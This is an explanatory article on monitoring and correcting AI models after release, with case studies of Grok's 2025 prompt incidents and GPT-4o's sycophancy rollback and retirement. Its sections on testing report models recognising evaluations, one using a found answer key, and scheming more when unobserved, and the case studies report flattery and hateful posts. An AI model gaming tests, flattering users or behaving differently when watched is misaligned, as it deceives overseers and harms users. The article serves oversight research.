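# Monitoring and correcting AI models after release

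## What can be watched and changed once a model is in use

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment of a word at a time. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, largely determine what it writes. After training and testing a model, developers usually release it by running it on their own computers and letting people use it through an app or a programming interface. Some developers instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run.

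Monitoring means measuring what a model does after release, and correction is any change the developer makes in response. A developer that runs its own model can do both for as long as the service lasts, because the traffic passes through its machines and it controls nearly every part of what users interact with.

### The parts of a deployed system

Users interact with a deployed system, which includes instructions, filters, tools and serving software as well as the model's weights. The instructions are in a system prompt, text the developer places before every conversation. The filters are mostly safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that check whether a request or answer falls in a forbidden category. Tools let the model search the web or run code, and the serving software spreads the work over many machines and sends back the reply.

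Two products can share an underlying model and differ in the parts added around it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it wrote that they were the same underlying model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the successor versions, attributes the difference to classifiers added on top of Fable.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and sorted what people monitor into five layers: the preparation of data, the model's path from input to output, the planning and tool use of an agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps), the computers and networks the system runs on, and the application in which somebody acts on the result. None of the sources covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. This matters in practice because a fault in one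 layer often shows up in another. For example, a bad answer may come from the model or from a search tool that returned an irrelevant page.

Behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed, because it also depends on the other parts in the same list. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, use the formula B = f(M, S, C), where behaviour (B) is a function of the model (M), the scaffold around it (S) and the context in which it runs (C). For example, the developer might rewrite a line of the system prompt, an engineer might alter the serving software to save money, or a search tool might start returning different pages. Users also change, bringing new topics and new tricks. Drift is the general word for a change over time in a system's behaviour or inputs. Naveed and colleagues point out that ordinary software monitoring can miss drift entirely, because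 the service stays up and returns well-formed answers while their quality falls.

### Why tests before release are not enough

One difficulty is that the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time, because the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text and the serving software normally uses them to pick one at random. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite this variability among their reasons for measuring systems again after release. Heavy use also means that failures a test would probably miss can happen every day. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of containing one, while a service that handles ten million conversations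 a day gives about 100 dangerous answers daily.

Test conditions are also tidier than real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do reliably in real tasks. Even the phrasing of a prompt can affect how a model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it found a gap of 24 percentage points on its scale between prompts phrased as questions and those phrased in other ways. A test made up only of questions would be a poor guide to how that model responds to people who state their opinions.

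The remaining difficulty is that some models recognise tests, and more testing of the same kind does not help with this. In March 2026 Anthropic published an incident report on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model inferred from how extremely specific the questions were that it might be facing a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

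*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was given 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues report the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. These results show that models can tell the difference when asked. Li and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether models consider the question unprompted or act on it.

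Reading a model's answers is a weak way to check whether it distinguishes tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the activations of six open-weight models, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. In each model, a probe (a small classifier that reads activations instead of text) separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of the distinction, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from casual chat logs, so the probe may partly be detecting a difference in style.

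Using a method for interpreting activations, Anthropic found signs that its models thought they were being tested in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had opted to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect these figures. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 (the long technical report that accompanies a release), Anthropic again described significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always put into words.

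The best evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in use comes from work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues also discuss. Covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and fell when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the resulting gap as ED = P_T − P_D, the rate of a behaviour under test conditions minus its rate in use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, well over the limit. They also prove that an average score over mixed conditions cannot reveal the gap, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other gets the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in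 both.

Outside testers have begun to respond to the problem of models recognizing tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often stated that it was in a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. A test leaves P_D uncertain, and the direct way to learn about it is to measure the system in use.

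### What NIST counts as monitoring

In the NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues define post-deployment as the period after a system goes into at least partial operation. They define monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They limit the term to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes studies of how many people adopt AI or how it affects the economy. Within those limits, they distinguish six categories of monitoring.

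| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Noticing that a model has gone stale |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Timing a task on given hardware and recording downtime |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Following how well people and the system work together over time |
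| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Looking for signs that a model is trying to subvert its monitors |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws and rules? | Checking that customers keep to the acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Looking for harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

The six categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Their main finding is that practitioners lack trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods and tools in all six. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what their organisation would do after a monitor found an anomaly. Databases of AI incidents exist, but each uses its own criteria for inclusion.

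Rao and colleagues drew this from three workshops in April and May 2025, with participants from government, industry and academia, and from 87 papers, all of which they sorted by theme. This method is good at showing what practitioners complain about, but it cannot show which kinds of monitoring work, and the papers stop at June 2025. The later review by Naveed and colleagues is more informative about which kinds work, though its findings are not encouraging. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation of it, 24 reported evaluations offline or under controlled conditions, and nine had tested it in live production. Most of the untested claims came from the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Standards are missing partly because there is not yet much evidence to base them on.

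### The means of correction

A developer that finds a fault has seven main ways to respond. From roughly the quickest to the slowest, they are:

1. New instructions change the system prompt, so the model starts each conversation from different text.
2. Filters change which requests reach the model and which answers reach the user.
3. Activation steering changes the model's activations at run time by adding a steering vector, a direction that strengthens or weakens a behaviour.
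4. Routing changes which model answers; in a fallback, the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.
5. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, through further training of the finished model.
6. A rollback replaces the current version of the system with an earlier one.
7. Withdrawal takes the model out of service.

The list is only roughly in order. A rollback can be very fast if the developer still has the old version, but it comes late in the list mostly because it loses all the newer version's improvements. A new filter can take weeks if the developer has to train a classifier for it first.

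The first four methods leave the model's weights unchanged, which makes them easy to undo, but any unwanted tendency in the weights is still there when an instruction fails or a filter misses something. Fine-tuning can change the tendency itself, but it requires a training run and a new round of tests, and it may also change behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

Steering falls between the two groups because it acts inside the model without permanently changing it. Steering too strongly damages the output. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, returned empty answers at certain combinations of steering strength and layer.

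Some evidence supports trying the lighter methods first. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, studied safety classifiers, which get worse as the traffic they classify moves away from their training data. They left the classifier unchanged and attached a small add-on that reads its internal representations, estimates the probability that each verdict departs from the developer's policy, and corrects the verdicts most likely to be wrong. The add-on caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had previously missed. Most episodes of drift needed no update to the classifier, and Sandoval and Topcu reserved fine-tuning for the rest. Safety classifiers have one narrow task, so the result may not carry over to a large model with an unwanted pattern of behavior.

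### From a signal to a repair

Whatever the method, the developer repeatedly observes the system, decides whether something is wrong and what to do, intervenes, and checks the result.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information for observing a model in use: data on how other products integrate and use it, data on how people use those products, and reports of impacts and incidents. Some monitors work during a conversation and can stop an answer before the user sees it. Offline monitoring reviews conversations or agent sessions after they happen, so it can be slower and more thorough.

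Most of the human effort goes into deciding. Naveed and colleagues divide the work into six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyse, respond) and find that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and nearly all of the investigation. The most common difficulty, reported in 31 of their sources, is finding the root cause of a fault across a system's many components. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills come next, in 30 sources. Both difficulties follow from the way a deployed system is divided among teams. If answers get worse, the cause may lie with the team that writes the system prompt, the team that runs the servers or the team that trained the model, and each can see only part of the evidence.

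Checking a change means repeating the original measurement afterward and also measuring things the change should not have affected. Naveed and colleagues' scheme has no separate stage for this, so it has to happen in the next round of observation. That works only if somebody recorded how the system behaved before the fault appeared. Participants in the NIST workshops said their field still lacks such baselines, as well as thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a response.

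### False alarms when harm is rare

A decision also depends on how reliable a flag is. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The share of traffic that is actually harmful or faulty is called the base rate. Suppose also that a monitor catches 80% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A day's traffic then divides as follows.

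| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,790 | 9,899,210 | 10,000,000 |

The monitor misses 200 harmful conversations (false negatives) and flags 99,990 harmless ones (false positives). It correctly flags 800, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. At one minute per flag, reading them all would take 210 people working eight-hour days. Blocking every flagged conversation automatically would save that labour but turn away about 100,000 innocent users a day. This is one reason developers add a second, more careful monitor behind a first one that uses less compute.

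The cause is the low base rate. With base rate b, catch rate c and false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is cb / (cb + f(1 − b)), and when b is tiny, f(1 − b) is much larger than cb, so most flags are wrong. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) describe a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing attempts. Their filter catches 90% of the phishing and has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it produces about 450 correct flags and 500 wrong ones. Nearly half its flags are right. The filter is only slightly better than the monitor in the table, but phishing is a hundred times more common than what that monitor looks for.

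Most monitors give each item a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold, which the developer can adjust. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. In the 10-million example, making half the flags correct while still catching as much harm would require a false-positive rate of about 0.008%, roughly 125 times lower than before. Raising the threshold alone would not achieve this, because the monitor would also catch less harm.

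Hitting a chosen false-positive rate is also harder than it sounds. Bista and colleagues had older language models score emails for signs of phishing or spam, and set thresholds in the usual way, on a sample of labelled emails, aiming for 1% false positives. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate on new emails was 4%, partly because the model gave only 11 distinct scores, which left few places to put a threshold.

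Conformal calibration limits false positives by using a separate set of 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. A new email's p-value is (1 + k) / 2,001, where k is the number of those legitimate emails that score at least as high. To hold false positives to 1%, the filter flags an email only if its p-value is 0.01 or less, meaning that at most 19 of the 2,000 score at least as high. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate fell to 0.8%, and its catch rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's catch rate fell much further, from 88.7% to 56.4%.

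Monitoring for very rare harm takes many calibration examples. Under the same formula, the smallest p-value that n examples can produce is 1 / (n + 1), so guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 0.008% takes about 12,500 conversations that someone has confirmed to be harmless. Even then, the monitor could flag only a conversation that scored higher than all of them.

The guarantee also assumes that harmless traffic continues to resemble the calibration set. Drift breaks that assumption, and so does changing the monitor. Bista and colleagues prescribe recalibrating after any update to the scoring model, which means freezing the new version, scoring a fresh set of legitimate examples, and recomputing the ranks before using the filter again.

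## Changing a model's written instructions: Grok in 2025

Rewriting the system prompt is usually the quickest way to change how a released model behaves, but it can easily cause new problems. Both were true of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok runs as an app and as an account, @grok, on Musk's social network X, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. In May 2025 and again in July, changes to its written instructions led the account to publish material that xAI then disowned.

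### How a prompt takes effect

xAI stores its system prompts as templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, so software can fill in the details for each conversation. For a reply on X, the model receives a single sequence of text, with the prompt first, followed by the earlier posts in the thread and the user's message.

The model computes P(y | s, u, a; w), the probability of each possible next fragment y given the system prompt s, the text u from the user and the thread, the answer a so far, and the weights w. Changing s can shift the probabilities for every fragment of every answer without changing w, so a new prompt needs no training. A new prompt reaches all users at once because every conversation starts from the same s. However, the process has no built-in delay during which someone might test the change.

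Each line of a prompt makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, by an amount that depends on the rest of the text, rather than being executed like a line of code. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* that models can react unpredictably to such instructions, especially ones that conflict with others from the platform or the user.

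A line in the system prompt meant for one subject is also present in conversations about every other subject, where the model may give it too much weight. The effect can be hard to predict from the wording. A press report in the AI Incident Database attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 partly to subtle phrasing in its system prompt.

### May: an instruction that spread to every subject

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the @grok prompt. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in answers to unrelated questions. Asked for a baseball player's statistics, it gave a figure, then moved on to farm attacks and an anti-apartheid song. When users objected, it apologised and returned to the subject, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts.

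People outside xAI drew attention to the replies. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, documented them that day, and journalists at Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed the pattern. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day.

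In a statement reproduced in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI fixed the problem by restoring the previous prompt. The statement did not quote the offending line or identify its author.

The best-known candidate for the line came from Grok. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got the bot to print its supposed instructions, including one to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that the bot might have made this up. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* also reports a theory from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. Fraser thought the wording was invented but the gist was right, and suspected that the instruction had gone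 to a separate model, which wrote a "Post Analysis" that the software then inserted into Grok's input. If so, reading Grok's system prompt would not have revealed the instruction.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". Grok may have applied that instruction to history in general. But the off-topic remarks had stopped the day before, and by 19 May xAI had not said whether the two faults were connected. By 21 May Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

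### July: three lines and a hostile thread

On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over that weekend xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". An update to the code that feeds the bot also went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. On 8 July @grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

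xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, and outsiders also suspected it. The company's own account on 12 July blamed something else. The code update had pulled in a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use, and it stayed live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day. Since xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, the bot probably kept running for at least three hours after that.

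To find the cause, xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour goes away. The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it identified:

- The bot tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
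- It should "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the original post contains.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a company might well want the third one in a social media bot. But according to xAI, they led the bot to set aside its "core values" to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in the thread, including hate speech. xAI said the instruction to follow the user's tone and context, in particular, made the bot stick to earlier posts in the thread when it should have refused. The same prompt could therefore have looked harmless in a test that used only polite questions.

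### Whether the prompt was the whole cause

There is fairly good evidence that changes to the prompt set off both faults. Each began after a change and ended soon after xAI reversed it or switched the bot off. On the day of the May fault, before xAI had explained it, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that the prompt was the likely cause. Guzdial reasoned that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. The first reason is weaker than the second because, as Riedl pointed out, badly done fine-tuning can also make a model apply a new pattern everywhere.

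The prompt change may not have been the whole cause, though. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that tweaking the system prompt cannot push other models into racism and Nazism. Willison adds that even if the prompt triggered the July behaviour, the fact that it could suggests that xAI takes a looser approach to safety than other developers. Hall pointed to the unfiltered online text on which developers initially train such models, and thought the changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce some of it. Musk came close to agreeing on 12 July. After several hours of trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, he wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He had a product to promote, since the same post promised that the next foundation model would be better, but he also admitted a fault that xAI's statement had not.

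The Decoder describes earlier signs that the prompt was not the only influence on Grok. In February 2025 xAI admitted that its prompt had kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. After the company removed the instruction, Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than they were originally. Tests in April again found that the bot no longer repeated its original criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or some other control on the output could explain this.

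The two accounts are compatible. Ablation can show that a line made a difference in Grok, but not that it would have had the same effect on another model. To separate the two causes, someone could give several companies' models the July instructions and the same threads, then count the hateful replies. If Bicking is right, most of the other models would refuse. Until someone reports such a comparison, the most likely explanation is that the prompt triggered the behaviour and Grok's training had made it easy to trigger. If so, restoring the old prompt stopped the July posts but did not fix the weakness in the model's weights.

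### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompts without review and to set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss. According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major AI companies to make their system prompts public at the time.

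This promise is also the easiest to check, and xAI kept it only in part. The company created a public repository, which SourcePulse still listed a year later. But Willison found that the "politically correct" line xAI blamed in July was missing from the repository's history. xAI was copying prompts into the repository by hand, and Willison recommended automatic updates whenever a new prompt goes live. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether the published text is what the model receives. Outsiders also collect prompts extracted from running chatbots, and one collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, includes Grok 4.2. Comparing an extracted prompt with the published one is a rough check at best, since a model can invent its instructions.

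Although xAI's publication of Grok's instructions was incomplete, the published text has been used in a lawsuit against the company. In July 2026 Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing xAI over sexualised images that Grok made of her, published her detailed claim. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that the claim relies on the publicly posted instructions, including one that the bot had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". GDN Online notes that the prompts also told Grok not to assist users clearly trying to commit crimes. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders hold a company accountable for what it wrote, which may also discourage other companies from publishing theirs.

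The other two promises are harder to judge from outside. The July fault arrived through a code update, so a rule that covered only edits to the prompt would have missed it. As for monitoring, xAI noticed the fault itself, but only the morning after the update. In a suit reported on 1 December 2026, over sexual images of real children, New Mexico alleges that the company did not heed warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has ruled on that claim, and it concerns images, not text. If it is true, more monitoring alone would not have solved the problem.

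### Change control for prompts

Software companies control changes to their code, and they should do the same for system prompts, which affect the product just as directly. Named approval means that a particular person other than the writer agrees to each change and is responsible for it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI already had a review process in May, but whoever edited the prompt got around it. The company had also blamed the February change on an employee who, according to its engineer Igor Babuschkin, acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". To prevent people from skipping review, the servers should reject any prompt that lacks a recorded approval.

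The version history should record the complete text that reaches the model, including whatever templates, code and other models add to it. A history of the prompt file alone would not have shown the old instructions that returned in July, or Fraser's "Post Analysis", if it existed.

Tests before rollout need to cover subjects unrelated to the change. If a new line in the prompt spoils a share r of unrelated answers, the chance that none of n random test questions reveals the fault is (1 − r)^n. At r = 5%, that chance is only about 0.6% for 100 questions, so a short list of questions about sport and pets would very probably have caught the fault in the May prompt. Catching the July fault would have required testing on hostile threads as well. Giving the new prompt to a small share of users first would help catch faults the testers did not anticipate.

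A rollback path means keeping the last good prompt ready and letting the staff on duty restore it without the approvals that a new prompt needs. They can run the ablation after the old version is back. If xAI had rolled back the prompt in July as soon as it noticed the bad replies, it would have prevented several hours of bad public posts.

But restoring a prompt does not remove what the bot has already published, and a bot that searches the web can read it again. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched online, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. On 15 July xAI announced that it had changed the prompt to tell Grok not to trust outside sources on questions about its own identity, and to avoid searching for answers to them. The company later had to add "even when asked" to the instruction about searching.

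## Updating the weights, rolling back and retiring: GPT-4o

A new system prompt does not change a model's weights, but OpenAI also updated GPT-4o's weights several times after adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. An April 2025 update made the model flatter users so heavily that the company rolled it back within days. OpenAI removed the model that August, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

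### How a fine-tuning update is made

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each involved new post-training, which starts from a base model that has learned only to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, the base model learns to imitate good answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

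The reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each signal. In the simplest form, the total reward is R = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …, where each r is one signal's score for the answer and each a is that signal's weight.

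Changing each signal's share of the total score can change which answer wins. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. The flattering answer wins once user ratings pass 37.5%, and at 40% it leads by 0.66 to 0.64. These numbers are only illustrative, but a developer can train a model to flatter people in this way without changing the signal that penalises flattery.

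### The checks before release

OpenAI builds an update from many small adjustments, tests them separately, and combines them into one candidate model. In spring 2025 OpenAI put each candidate through four kinds of checks:

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of questions, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Expert testers spend a lot of time talking to the model, to get a feel for how it behaves. OpenAI's informal name for this is "vibe checks".
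- Safety evaluations look mostly at harm that a malicious user could do, and also at answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result can block the launch.
- An A/B test gives the new version to a small number of users while others keep the old one. OpenAI then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

A/B tests assign users to model versions at random, so a difference between two large groups probably comes from the model. These tests show what users prefer well, but they can miss harm that doesn't affect what the developer measures. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but mostly to track its progress over time, so a poor score would not normally have stopped a release.

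### The update of April 2025

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

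This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had less evidence for it than xAI had for its explanation of Grok's July posts. xAI could delete instructions and see immediately whether the behaviour stopped. To test a reward signal the same way, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it, and it reports no such experiment in its account, which it calls an early assessment. OpenAI also mentions ChatGPT's system prompt only as part of the repair, which doesn't support the press report that partly blamed the prompt's wording.

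The update passed the tests in OpenAI's launch process because none of them tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B test was a poor substitute because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. OpenAI could therefore expect a good result whether or not the answers had improved.

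Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust good figures from users over a few testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

Users described the problem more bluntly. On OpenAI's own forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one complained of "absurd, unearned praise", such as "You are divine and chosen". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a more worrying case from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also led the model to fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, so it treated the episode as a possible safety problem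 as well as an annoyance.

### The prompt patch and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night, about two days after the full release, they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, but this left the altered weights in use. On Monday 28 April they therefore began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

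OpenAI published its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison called it "relatively thin", but thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything about the fault on its news site. The forum user wanted to know when people would be told how the model changes from day to day. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

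OpenAI also promised to change its release process. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, announce small updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

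The sycophancy tests would have had the best chance of catching the April fault. Volunteers might have liked the model as much as the A/B group did, and so missed the fault unless OpenAI asked them more probing questions than whether they liked it. The promise about testers' impressions may be the hardest to keep, because someone has to delay a launch based on an impression. But some faults probably can't be caught any other way. In a March 2026 entry in its *Model release notes*, OpenAI wrote of a later model that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

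### Removal, return and rerouting

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown attached to the model. According to OpenAI (2026), subscribers said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

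The Decoder also describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, so the April rollback probably only returned its sycophancy to the earlier level. Some of what OpenAI regarded as a fault was close to what these subscribers valued. Unlike correcting wrong arithmetic answers, which a developer can expect to please users, correcting excessive agreeableness takes something away from people who enjoy it, and their ratings will count against the change.

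In September 2025 OpenAI tried a narrower correction that kept GPT-4o available. When ChatGPT's software detected signs of acute distress, it sent the message to a version of GPT-5, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The switch applied to individual messages, and ChatGPT told users which model was in use if they asked. Subscribers objected that they were not getting the model they had picked.

This routing resembles the fallback that some developers use after a safety flag, except that OpenAI chose the second model because it handles the subject better. Routing needs no retraining, and it limits the change to conversations where a sycophantic answer could do the most damage. However, it depends on an automated judgement about each message, and because most messages are ordinary, even a low false-positive rate would divert many harmless ones. Someone writing a sad short story with GPT-4o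 could find that a different model, with a different style, had written the next paragraph.

### Retirement from ChatGPT

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth, creative help and choice of tone that subscribers had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use, and acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

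The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's importance to the people who could use it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if one user in twenty paid, for example, the share among subscribers would be 2%. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users as early as April 2025, and 0.1% of a service that size can be hundreds of thousands of people.

After the retirement, developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Existing conversations continued with newer models. Users who moved to GPT-5.1 for its personality soon had to move again, because OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 11 March.

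### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic also retires models, since the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number. It can bring a retired model back because it keeps the weights, which costs much less than running the model for the public. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

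Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, and records any preferences it expresses about future models. The company does this because it is uncertain whether models have experiences or interests that matter morally, but it does not promise to act on the answers. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic responded with a page of advice for those users.

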